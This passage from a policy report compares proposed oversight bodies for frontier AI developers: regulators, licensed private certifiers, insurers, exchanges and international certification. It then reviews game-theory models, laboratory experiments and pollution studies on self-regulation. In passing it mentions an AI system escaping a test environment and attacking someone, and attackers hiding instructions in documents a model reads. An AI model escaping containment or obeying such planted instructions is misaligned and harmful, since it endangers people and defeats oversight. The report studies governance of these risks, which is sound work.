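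The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, concludes that the requirement would bind developers only to the extent that CAISI has enough people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. A shortage of testers would leave tests unfinished without hurting the developer, so the industry would have little reason to lobby for CAISI's budget. The institute also warns that there might be a period when neither state nor federal oversight works. OpenAI wants federal law to override state laws on frontier safety, which Congress could do in a day, but the tests and certified assessors would take years to put in place.

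OpenAI does propose penalties for companies that break the reporting and safety rules, and it opposes blanket protection from liability for severe harm. Penalties and liability would give a developer some reason to take a bad finding seriously, but they would not let anyone outside the company prevent the release. This design would therefore do little to change who has authority, which is one of the three kinds of effect a coordinating body can have.

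### A regulator that can block, and perhaps slow, development

Eight days later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a different view of the release decision in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which can kill many people if badly designed or operated, and proposed a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release if outside testing found unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, or automated research that made the other three worse. Either a public agency or licensed private organisations could run the tests.

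Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework with the essay. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of ARI's threshold, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. A developer would write its own safety framework and risk reports. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted risk report, examine the most capable models, and state in a published review where it disagreed. To stop developers from choosing lenient evaluators, the government could rate evaluators on rigour and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases.

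Anthropic is less definite about who should block a model, and lists several options. In one, the agency could act only if the required reports were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little time or access, or if the developer's assessment or the evaluator's review had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency's own opinion of the risk would not be enough. If one of these conditions was met, it could fine the company or stop it from releasing further models until the company had fixed the problem. These limits would make it hard for an administration to punish a company it disliked. They would also make the evaluator's judgment decisive, so a company would have much more to gain from an evaluator that was reluctant to reach a clear conclusion. Assigning evaluators at random therefore seems essential to this option, though Anthropic presents it only as a possibility.

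By November Amodei wanted to go further, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of frontier development. The government could block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposes a pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. The waiting period would stop firms from deciding for themselves how fast to use their own models internally, which almost every other design lets them do. To enforce the waiting period, inspectors would need to see what those models were doing each day, which is a good argument for having evaluators on site.

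Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that the proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. The politics may change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. However, Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the White House may resist.

### Three proposals in Congress

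By early December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals, none of which had become law. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Democratic Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could block a model, but developers would have less guidance beforehand about what would lead to a block. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. If the regulator fell behind, the model would stay off the market, which is the reverse of OpenAI's rule on delay. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies and make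 developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Trahan had earlier negotiated a different bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with the Republican Jay Obernolte. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws. LawAI also argues for legislation on grounds that should appeal to the companies themselves. It says the government has been intervening under powers not designed for frontier AI, without due process for the company affected. A statute would give developers reasons for decisions and a way to challenge them, even if it also gave the regulator more power.

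### Several private bodies competing for developers

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that one government regulator could adapt quickly enough. He proposes that a public commission license several private bodies, each with its own standards, tests and ways of monitoring. A developer could choose one to certify it and audit it each year. One body might specialise in open-weight models, for example, and another in start-ups that build on other companies' models. Ball expects AI to change how regulators work, and thinks competition would help to discover better methods. The commission would check that applicants were competent and independent of industry, but would not have broad power to write rules.

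The idea comes from *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In their version, a company must choose a licensed regulator but can switch to a cheaper or more efficient one. Ball makes joining voluntary, so his proposal has to give companies a reason to join.

Ball would protect certified developers from tort liability, the legal responsibility to compensate people for harm. If a customer used a certified developer's model to defraud thousands of people, the victims could not sue the developer. Ball compares this to the telephone company, which is not liable for fraud committed over its lines. He also worries that without such protection, judges and juries with no expertise in AI would set the first real safety standards as they decided individual accident cases. The protection would not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly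 negligent. Nor would it cover harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as a system that escaped from a test environment and attacked someone.

Because the bodies compete, developers might all choose the most lenient one. Ball's safeguard is that all of a body's clients lose their protection if its licence is revoked. Suppose three developers use the same lax body, and one releases a model that helps a customer shut down a hospital's computers. If the commission finds that the body ignored warning signs, it can revoke the licence, and the other two developers lose their protection too. Each developer therefore has a reason to avoid a body with careless clients.

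This would work better in an industry with hundreds of firms. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If three of them used the same body, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, and a commission might well look for a milder response. Ball admits that the penalty is blunt and intends it only for serious misconduct. A developer would also find it hard to judge how careless the body's other clients were, since it could not see their audits.

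Ball and the advocates of a public regulator disagree more about what a developer should gain by passing an examination than about who does the testing. ARI and Anthropic both insist that passing should give a developer no immunity. Ball suggests a compromise in which developers would have full protection from liability only below a threshold of harm, such as $500 million of property damage. Above it, a developer might have only a presumption that it had taken reasonable care, or no protection at all. This seems better suited to catastrophic risks than full immunity, because developers could still be held liable for the greatest harms.

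Under Ball's plan, nobody outside the company could stop a release. The private body could withdraw a certificate, but a developer willing to face lawsuits could release the model anyway. A developer that already thought courts were unlikely to hold it responsible would also have little reason to join.

### An insurer with money at risk

Insurers have a more direct interest in preventing accidents because they pay for them. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that this interest could make insurers effective private regulators for frontier AI. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, but the company did not fund the research.

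The argument is that ordinary liability gives a company too little reason to guard against a disaster that would bankrupt it several times over, because the company cannot lose more than it owns. Competition and overconfident founders make the problem worse. Insurance could correct some of this by making the company pay a yearly premium for the risk of a remote disaster. However, it also creates moral hazard, because a company whose losses are covered has less reason to be careful. Insurance therefore reduces harm only if the insurer's inspections, prices and conditions reduce risk by more than moral hazard increases it.

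Trout thinks an ordinary insurance requirement would fail this test. If many AI companies had to carry about $100 million of cover for all sorts of accidents, insurers would compete for customers, exclude catastrophes and wait for claims before working out the risk. The largest developers would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, so no outsider would check them.

The better requirement would apply only to a few frontier developers and a few named catastrophic risks. Each developer would need about $2 billion or more of cover from an insurer with a high financial-strength rating, and captives would not count. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer up to several hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly price of 6–10% of the maximum payout. At that price, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. The ordinary market would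 probably not offer cover much beyond $500 million.

The gap is meant to push the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, as nuclear operators did. The government could encourage this by threatening to create a joint underwriting association instead, a pool in which insurance companies have to cover the risk together. A pool would charge more, and Trout expects it to do less to prevent losses. Either way, one insurer would cover all the frontier developers. It would keep the benefit of any safety research it paid for, whereas an insurer with competitors might lose its newly safer customers to a cheaper rival. Developers could help with the shortage of experts by lending engineers to a mutual.

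The law would specify the risks to be covered and the amount of cover, while the insurer would set conditions and inspect the developer. The insurer might, for example, require a particular defence against attackers who hide instructions in documents the model reads. If the law barred developers from operating without cover, an insurer's refusal could stop a release. Apart from these limits, the developer would decide what to build and how to meet the conditions.

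A mutual's members would pay for one another's accidents, so they would have more reason to want strict rules than members of an ordinary industry body. But there would still be few of them, and they would all want low premiums. Trout relies on the rating requirement to keep the insurer from underpricing the risk. If courts judge developers by the industry's usual practices, a single insurer could also reduce its losses by keeping those practices modest, since a higher standard would make it easier for victims to win. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

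Pricing is a more serious difficulty. Trout acknowledges that insurers may be unable to tell which developer has the safer technology, and suggests that they could still charge more to companies that operate on a larger scale. This would discourage rapid expansion but do little to reward care. In Trout's case studies, insurers have priced nuclear accidents fairly well, but they were unprepared for the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long business closures during the COVID-19 pandemic. Loss of control over an AI system looks more like the events they were unprepared for. Insurance also cannot compensate for a loss so large that no insurer or court survives to handle the claims.

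### Rules for listed companies

A stock exchange could make AI safety a condition of listing. The Long-Term Stock Exchange, a US exchange that already requires listed companies to publish policies on long-term strategy, has filed AI safety standards with the SEC. Exchanges are self-regulatory organizations (SROs), so this approach can use an existing supervisor and rule-approval procedure. Listing standards also reach a company's directors and investors, who can influence its budget as well as a particular model.

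The exchange would write the standard and check compliance, subject to the SEC's oversight. The exchange's main sanction would be to delist the company's shares. That could cost shareholders a lot of money, but it would not stop the developer from releasing a model whenever it chose.

A company can also choose where to list. Google's parent company trades on Nasdaq, and a developer that disliked another exchange's safety rules could list there too. A developer that stayed private would not have to follow any exchange's rules. Congress dealt with a similar problem in 2002, when it made every exchange require listed companies to have independent audit committees. A comparable law for AI would prevent developers from choosing an exchange with weaker rules, but it would remove the main advantage of listing rules, which is that they do not need a new statute.

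### An international body that certifies countries

These arrangements do little about a developer that operates abroad and doesn't need American customers or investors. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. Each country would regulate its own developers, and the organisation would check whether that regulation met international standards. The model comes partly from civil aviation, where an international body audits how well governments oversee their airlines.

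Participating countries would enforce the certificate through trade. They would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from an uncertified country, and they could also refuse to sell that country specialised chips. A government that wanted access to those markets would have to control its developers. The national regulator would decide whether to stop a release, and the developer would keep whatever freedom its country's law allowed.

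Ball sees no current path to such a system because of the rivalry between the United States and China, and he wonders how anyone could police it without global surveillance. He would build domestic institutions first and design them so that other countries could adopt them. The import ban would also be hard to enforce, since a machine part designed with the help of an uncertified model looks like any other part. Restrictions on chips are easier to check, but they work only while the countries that make the best chips agree to them.

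### Gains and losses against a supervised SRO

| Design | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who can stop a release | What the firm decides alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARI | Regulator | Government, later with private verifiers | Officials for 72 hours, then a court | How to meet the minimum |
| OpenAI | Congress, with technical standards from CAISI | CAISI and certified outsiders | Nobody outside the firm | Whether and when to release |
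| Anthropic (June) | Statute, with each firm writing its own framework | Independent evaluator | Agency or court, depending on the option | Its framework, and release unless there is a violation |
| Ball | Each licensed body | The same body | Nobody outside the firm | Whether to join, which body to use, and when to release |
| Trout | Insurer, for risks named in law | Insurer | Insurer, if cover is compulsory for operating | How to meet the insurer's conditions |
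| Listing rules | Exchange, overseen by the SEC | Exchange | Nobody outside the firm | Where to list and when to release |
| Trager and colleagues | International body for countries, governments for firms | The same bodies | National regulator | Whatever national law allows |

A public regulator avoids the constitutional dispute over private enforcement, and industry has no vote on who leads it. But it lacks the supervised SRO's main advantages, which are a secure income from a levy and a board that the president cannot dismiss. ARI and OpenAI both propose special hiring powers, but a later Congress could still cut the regulator's budget. ARI's proposed use of the courts would protect better against political pressure, at least for emergency orders.

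Ball's competing bodies would allow more experimentation, and the capture of one would not corrupt the others. But rival developers would not all face the same rules, and a developer could refuse to join any body. Like Frazier's mini-FINRAs, Ball's bodies would also compete for the few qualified testers.

An insurer loses money when it approves a dangerous developer, while the staff of a self-regulatory organization (SRO) might lose only their reputation. But insurers would focus mostly on harms for which someone could claim compensation, and the public would have little say over the conditions they set for coverage. Stock exchange listing rules could take effect sooner than a new SRO, but would carry less authority over what developers release. International certification would apply most widely but take the longest to set up, and each country would still need a domestic body to oversee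 its developers.

Some of these designs could work alongside a supervised SRO. For example, Congress could require the SRO's members to carry Trout's catastrophe insurance. If the insurer sharply raised a developer's premium just after the SRO passed that developer's model, the government supervisor would have a good reason to re-examine the SRO's test.

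## What game theory and laboratory experiments predict

Several of these designs would let a developer refuse to join the body, or leave it later. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help show when a developer with that freedom would follow the rules anyway.

Competing developers face a free-rider problem. Suppose every firm would be better off if all of them tested their models carefully, because one serious accident would frighten customers away from the whole industry. Each firm pays for its own tests, but the benefit of fewer accidents goes to everyone. A firm that skips its tests keeps most of that benefit as long as its rivals go on testing. If its rivals skip theirs too, a firm that tests alone falls behind. Each firm does better by skipping in both cases, so firms that act sensibly on their own can all end up skipping their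 tests, which leaves them worse off than if they had all tested.

In a preliminary working paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) argues that AI development fits this pattern and that agreements between developers are unusually hard to enforce. The standard solution is repeated dealings, in which firms can sustain cooperation by withdrawing it from anyone who cheats. This works only if firms are patient, expect the contest to continue, and can see what the others are doing. Dasdan thinks these conditions fail in AI. That seems too pessimistic about visibility, since outside examiners could let firms see whether their rivals test their models. Patience is harder to secure, because a firm that expects its next model to give it a decisive lead has little reason to care how its rivals will treat it afterwards.

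A coordinating body is meant to solve the problem by penalizing firms that skip tests, but firms can also free-ride on the body itself by staying outside it. Economists call this the second-order free-rider problem, and it is the main difficulty for a voluntary body.

### When it pays to skip a test

The figures in this example are invented. A firm saves $200 million by skipping a required test, mostly because it can release its model sooner. The oversight body has a 40% chance of catching the firm. Membership in the body is worth $50 million to the firm, perhaps because some customers prefer to buy from members.

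In a voluntary body, a firm caught skipping the test can pay the fine or leave. Leaving costs it $50 million, so it will never pay a larger fine, even if the rules set one. Skipping the test therefore costs it at most 0.4 × $50 million = $20 million on average. The firm skips the test and comes out at least $180 million ahead on average.

If the law makes exit impossible, the firm has to pay whatever the fine is. Complying is then cheaper when 0.4 times the fine is more than $200 million, so the fine must be above $500 million. The table changes one number at a time.

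| Case | Most the firm risks in a voluntary body | What it does there | Fine needed if it cannot leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original figures | $20 million | Skips | Above $500 million |
| Chance of detection rises to 0.8 | $40 million | Skips | Above $250 million |
| Detection is certain | $50 million | Skips | Above $200 million |
| Membership is worth $600 million | $240 million | Tests, if the fine is high enough | Above $500 million |
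| The test costs $15 million | $20 million | Tests, if the fine is high enough | Above $37.5 million |

In a compulsory body, doubling the chance of detection halves the necessary fine. Better detection doesn't help on its own in the voluntary body, because even a firm that is certain to be caught would rather lose its membership than pay for the test. Membership would have to be worth more than $500 million before a firm would gain by paying for the original test. Governments could raise that value by buying only from members, as Thomas suggests for developers that follow approved standards. Ball's protection from lawsuits would also make membership more valuable.

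The other route is to make the test cheaper. With the original figures, the voluntary body can enforce a rule that costs less than $20 million to follow. This suggests that such a body will succeed most with rules that firms don't much mind. Several modest improvements together can also be enough. If detection rises to 0.8, membership is worth $150 million and the test costs $100 million, the firm risks up to $120 million by skipping the test, so it does the test.

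The example leaves out some reasons for complying. Engineers may insist on the test, and it may find faults that the firm would want to fix anyway. Bad publicity also hurts a firm even after it leaves the body. If exposure would cost the firm $500 million in sales whether or not it stayed, its expected loss from skipping the test would rise to 0.4 × $550 million = $220 million, and testing would be cheaper. A voluntary body that publishes its findings may therefore have more power than one that keeps them confidential, as long as customers care about the findings.

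### A race with no coordinating body

How much a firm gains by skipping a test depends on how close its rivals are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between several teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

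A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, the team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners.

In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting a rival win. But lower safety also adds a risk of disaster in the one race out of *n* that it would have won anyway, where *n* is the number of teams. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). If that number is above 1, teams choose full safety. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own safety.

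With μ and enmity (*e*) both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. Halving the enmity between the five teams lowers it to 60%.

Knowing more about capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. For two teams with full enmity and μ = 2, the formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and about 42% if both know everything. In the last case, a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead. However, when enmity is low and cutting corners matters a lot, sharing all the information can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if capabilities are private and skill matters greatly, because only weak teams then take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

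This could be a problem for a coordinating body that tests unreleased models, because members might hurry if the results showed how close their rivals were. The body would do better to share incident reports and testing methods widely but withhold capability scores from competitors. Armstrong and colleagues also suggest reducing enmity through shared discoveries, joint projects or common aims, and mention agreements that would move teams to a safer outcome than the equilibrium.

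Their model does not include a body that could enforce such an agreement. It also assumes that only one developer wins and that each chooses its level of safety only once, whereas real developers release one model after another and several sell their models at the same time. The percentages are not forecasts, but it is plausible that developers lose more by being cautious when there are more rivals and more hostility between them.

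### Pledges that bind only the firms that make them

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds penalties to a model of a race. Two developers compete for a large prize, and each works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs more and is slower, but an unsafe winner may suffer a disaster and lose all its gains. The simulation has 100 developers, who meet in pairs and tend to copy whoever is doing better.

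When unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work, the outcome depends on the probability of disaster. Below about 33%, the two developers earn more on average if both work unsafely. They collect their rewards 1.5 times as fast and keep them at least two times out of three, so the extra speed more than makes up for the losses. Above about 78%, developers choose safety without any outside pressure. Between these levels, both would earn more if both worked safely, but they tend to work unsafely anyway.

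A penalty for all unsafe work can reduce racing in this middle range. But if the penalty is easy to impose and severe, it also stops developers from taking risks below 33%, where Han and colleagues count caution as a loss. They therefore let developers pledge, before the race, to work safely. The pledge takes effect only if both developers make it. If one breaks it, either its partner or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. Nobody punishes a developer that refused to pledge.

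With this option, developers mostly raced when the risk was low and mostly worked safely when it was high. In the lower part of the middle range of risk, the most successful strategy was to pledge, keep the pledge, punish a partner who cheated, and race against anyone who refused to pledge. Racing against those who refused made refusal unattractive, because they faced a racing rival instead of a careful one they could easily overtake. When punishment harmed the punisher as much as the cheat, some developers pledged and then cheated.

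The result is encouraging for voluntary bodies, but it depends on a narrow meaning of "voluntary". Developers in the model choose whether to join but cannot then escape the penalty by leaving, whereas the firm in the invented example could. In the model, the punisher also sees every violation. Withholding caution from one rival is simple when only two developers are racing, but in a body with a dozen members, a firm that starts racing against one outsider is also racing against the eleven members that kept their pledges. The paper says a version with more players would lead to the same broad conclusions, but it doesn't analyze such a version for pledges.

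A more basic problem is that the model includes only losses to the developer that took the risk, not deaths outside the company. If it included those deaths, racing would make sense only at risks well below 33%, and letting developers refuse the pledge would look much less harmless.

### Why a body made up of organisations avoids binding decisions

In these models, penalties are automatic. Ahrne and Brunsson's theory of meta-organizations gives reasons to doubt that an oversight body would penalize a powerful member.

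A meta-organization depends on its members and cannot replace a large one that leaves the way a company can replace an employee. The members also compete with it for authority, because they no longer settle alone the questions that it settles. It tends to look for consensus and put off questions that divide its members. It prefers standards and recommendations, which members can interpret for themselves, to orders backed by penalties.

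In the invented example, this would weaken the voluntary body further. The firm would pay a fine of $40 million because membership is worth $50 million to it. But the body cannot see how much the firm values membership. If it guesses too high and sets a fine above that value, the firm would leave, and the body would lose the firm's fees and its claim to cover the frontier. A cautious body would probably set the fine low or issue a warning.

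The theory describes a tendency with exceptions, including the two best-known meta-organizations. The European Union makes laws that bind its members, but it does so under treaties that set up a court and allow majority votes. FIFA has power over national football associations because it can suspend them, and their teams have no other World Cup to enter. An AI safety body would have nothing comparable to withhold unless governments, insurers or large customers made membership a condition of doing business with them.

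### The threat that the government will step in

Political scientists use the phrase "the shadow of hierarchy" for the claim that self-regulation works when the state threatens to regulate if it fails. The state may never have to act, because firms accept a moderate cost now to avoid a law they expect to cost them more.

To illustrate with the same invented figures, suppose a new law would cost the firm $3 billion, and the chance of such a law would rise by 20 percentage points if the firm walked out after the body caught it skipping the test. That adds $600 million to the cost of leaving, bringing it to $650 million. The firm's expected loss from skipping the test is now 0.4 × $650 million = $260 million, so the test is worth doing. If leaving raised the chance of a law by only 5 points, the expected loss would be $80 million and the firm would skip the test.

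The threat of legislation can motivate firms to restrain themselves only if it depends on what they do. If a law is coming anyway, self-restraint gains them nothing, and if Congress will never agree on one, they have nothing to avoid. Firms also have reason to do just enough to delay legislation and then relax once lawmakers lose interest. Even when the threat is believable, firms have reason to free-ride, because a law would burden the whole industry while each firm considers only its own share. A large developer might welcome a law that hurt its smaller rivals more.

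Thomas's design gives the supervisor power to write rules, partly in an attempt to make the threat permanent, because the threat that a voluntary body relies on can fade after an election.

### People who choose a group that can punish them

Laboratory experiments can test whether people would submit to penalties. They usually use a public goods game, which has the same structure as the free-rider problem. Each player receives some money and can keep it or put it into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot and divides it equally among the players, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by keeping everything.

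*Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) describes an experiment of this kind, which Gürerk first published in 2006 with Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach. Eighty-four undergraduates at the University of Erfurt in Germany, in seven populations of 12, played 30 rounds anonymously. At the start of each round, every player chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. Players then received 20 units of money and decided how much to contribute to their group's pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among its members. In a group of eight, a player therefore got back only 0.2 for each unit contributed.

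Members of the sanctioning group then saw what the others had contributed and could spend up to 20 more units on rewarding and punishing them. Each unit spent took three units from the other player if used as a punishment, or gave that player one unit if used as a reward.

At first only 36.9% of the players chose the sanctioning group, and they earned less than the others because they spent so much on punishment. By the last round 92.9% had chosen it, and they contributed 19.4 of their 20 units on average. The few who remained in the other group contributed nothing. From about the fifth round, a high contributor in the sanctioning group earned more than a free-rider in the other group. About 13% of all the players started this shift by joining the sanctioning group in the first round, contributing a lot and paying to punish those who did not. Later arrivals mostly copied them, and as contributions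 rose there was less to punish.

In *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 participants in seven European countries. The result met all their replication criteria in five of the seven laboratories. In Oxford only 64% of players chose the sanctioning group in the last round, and in Oxford and Warsaw its members did not earn significantly more than the other players. The early reluctance to join the sanctioning group was less robust than the final result, since more than half of the players in every laboratory chose it in the first round.

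Two follow-up experiments in Gürerk's dissertation are relevant to the design of an oversight body. In one, a group that could only reward its members began with fairly high contributions, which then fell to low levels. Most rewards went to players who were already contributing. This is a mild reason to doubt Hassabis's hope that developers will join his standards body for the prestige. In the other, players who saw the results of earlier games were more willing to join a group that could punish them, and they wasted less on punishment at the start. A coordinating body might also attract firms more easily if it could show them that a similar body had benefited its members.

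However, the experiment's design makes joining more attractive than it would be for a developer. Players who left the sanctioning group lost any share in its pot, whereas an AI company that stays outside a safety body still benefits if its rivals' caution prevents an accident that would damage the industry. Players also saw every contribution, and nobody could break the norm and then leave before being punished. Players punished each other, which is closer to the peer pressure among nuclear operators than to a central body that fines its members.

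### A vote on whether to create the body

*Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) reports an experiment at the University of Amsterdam in which players could benefit from an organisation without joining it. Of the 164 participants, 88 could set up an organisation, and they played 20 rounds in fixed groups of four. In each round, players first said whether they were willing to join an organisation that would commit its members to contribute all 20 of their points. The willing players then voted, and the organisation formed only if they all agreed. Its members split the two-point cost. Anyone who stayed out could contribute nothing and still collect an equal share of the pot.

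In one version, each point in the pot paid 0.4 points to every player. If nobody contributed, everyone kept 20 points. If all four joined, each ended with 31.5. If only three joined, each member ended with 23.3, while the outsider, who contributed nothing, ended with 44. Three players could thus gain by going ahead without the fourth, but most of the total gain would go to the fourth.

Three purely self-interested players should accept this, but the real players usually refused. The table gives the share of cases in which the willing players voted to create the organisation. In the second version, each point in the pot returned 0.65 to every player, which made cooperation more valuable.

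| Players willing to join | Approved when a point pays 0.4 | Approved when a point pays 0.65 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 0% | 28% |
| Two | 3% | 38% |
| Three | 23% | 37% |
| All four | 69% | 91% |

Overall, when someone proposed an organisation, groups created one 43% of the time in the first version and 61% in the second. Most of these organisations included everyone, and that share grew as players gained experience. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute the refusals to a sense of fairness among players, who would rather give up some money than let an outsider profit from their effort.

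The remaining 76 participants played the same games without the option to form an organisation, providing a comparison that is hard to find for real firms. In the first version, having the option roughly doubled average contributions, from 5.0 to 10.6 points. In the second, contributions rose only from 12.4 to 14.1, a difference that could be due to chance. Failed attempts may also have done harm. When groups in the second version didn't form an organisation, their members contributed 8.5 points on average, less than the 12.4 points contributed by people who never had the option.

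If developers behave similarly, one important holdout could stop a voluntary body from forming, even when the other firms would gain from it. Compulsory membership would remove that obstacle. A rule that commitments take effect only once every major developer has signed might also remove it, but would give the last firm to sign a lot of bargaining power.

These experiments are good at isolating causes because researchers can change one rule at a time. They show that people sometimes accept binding rules even when they have a chance to free-ride. But participants in both studies earned only about €24 on average for a session of two hours or a little more, so a student who voted against an unequal arrangement gave up very little. A company's directors, by contrast, would have to explain to shareholders why they had turned down a profitable deal out of resentment. Developers may still refuse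 to join a body that leaves a developer out, because the outsider could overtake them, and the experiments did not include a race of that kind.

They also cannot show how large a fine would have to be to change a developer's behaviour, or whether the developer could hide a violation. Once the Amsterdam players had formed an organisation, the software contributed their points for them, so cheating was impossible. In an additional test, members could cheat but received a penalty that made it unprofitable. Those groups learned more slowly but otherwise behaved much the same. A real body would first have to discover the violation and then win any dispute over the penalty. Field studies of sanctions in other industries are a better guide to whether it could do so.

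### Role-playing the AI race

*Intelligence Rising* is a strategy game in which teams play governments and technology companies, usually the United States, China and firms such as Microsoft or Tencent. Each turn, they divide their research effort and choose policy actions, some in secret, as they work towards an AI powerful enough to transform society. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) collects three facilitators' impressions from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

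The facilitators found that cooperation was hard and usually happened only when a government imposed it, by nationalising a company or forming a partnership with it. Companies racing for the most advanced AI tended to ignore safety until late in the game, or tried to persuade governments to pay for it. In the few games where players agreed to slow down or develop the technology together, teams often defected, usually those with large research resources. Players rarely prioritised auditing the companies, even though deception was frequent. Building trust early and making agreements with strong verification gave the best chance of a good outcome.

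This fits the theory that voluntary restraint breaks down as the prize gets closer, but it is weak evidence about real companies. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of players' actions and co-wrote the paper. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, and the paper does not report how many agreements the players made or broke. Some of the pattern comes from the rules. After a treaty, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it wanted to defect, and made defection easier if the players had put little work into verification.

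Most players were interested in AI risk, and in at least ten games a majority worked in AI development or governance. Their knowledge makes their moves more realistic than a random group's. But someone playing a chief executive for an afternoon has no investors to answer to and no reputation to protect the next day. Players may defect to make the ending more exciting, or cooperate because they think a responsible person should.

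Role-play is more useful for finding weaknesses in a design than for estimating how often it would fail. Teams repeatedly signed agreements in public and continued the forbidden research in secret. Teams that had fallen behind also repeatedly broke into the leader's systems to steal its work. A coordinating body that examined only the models its members submitted for release would miss the secret research and could do nothing about the theft.

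## Statistical studies of self-regulation in other industries

Pollution records provide the best data outside the laboratory on whether firms follow rules they have agreed to. Since 1987, US factories that handle toxic chemicals above set amounts have had to report their releases to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Members and non-members of an industry scheme report in the same way, so researchers can compare them.

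Much of this research is about Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. In the 1990s its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no pollution targets. Companies had to keep reducing their waste, but King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that using less paper in their offices would count. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. The industry's trade association had a policy of expelling companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

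### Pollution at Responsible Care's members

King and Lenox used data for 1987–1996 from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally release, and scored each facility by how far its releases were above or below that amount.

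Firms that polluted heavily for their line of business were more likely to belong to the programme in 1990, soon after it began. After that, the yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members, compared with about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention to the firms outside it. The programme may also have had little to do with the change, since the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that Lenox credited the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

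When King and Lenox compared each firm with its own record, the members' slower progress was no longer statistically significant. But this test depended on the few firms that joined or left, and membership grew only from 130 to 160 firms between 1990 and 1996. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that the programme did not speed up its members' progress, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

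Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for the fact that firms choose whether to join the programme. They looked for factors that affect a firm's decision to join but do not directly affect pollution at the plant they are studying. Suppose local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining then costs Dow less, so all its plants, including one in Louisiana, are more likely to become members. The pressure in New Jersey gives the Louisiana plant no direct reason to pollute less. If plants that became members for this sort of reason also became cleaner, that would suggest the programme caused some of the improvement.

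A study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 found that membership in a self-regulation program raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline.

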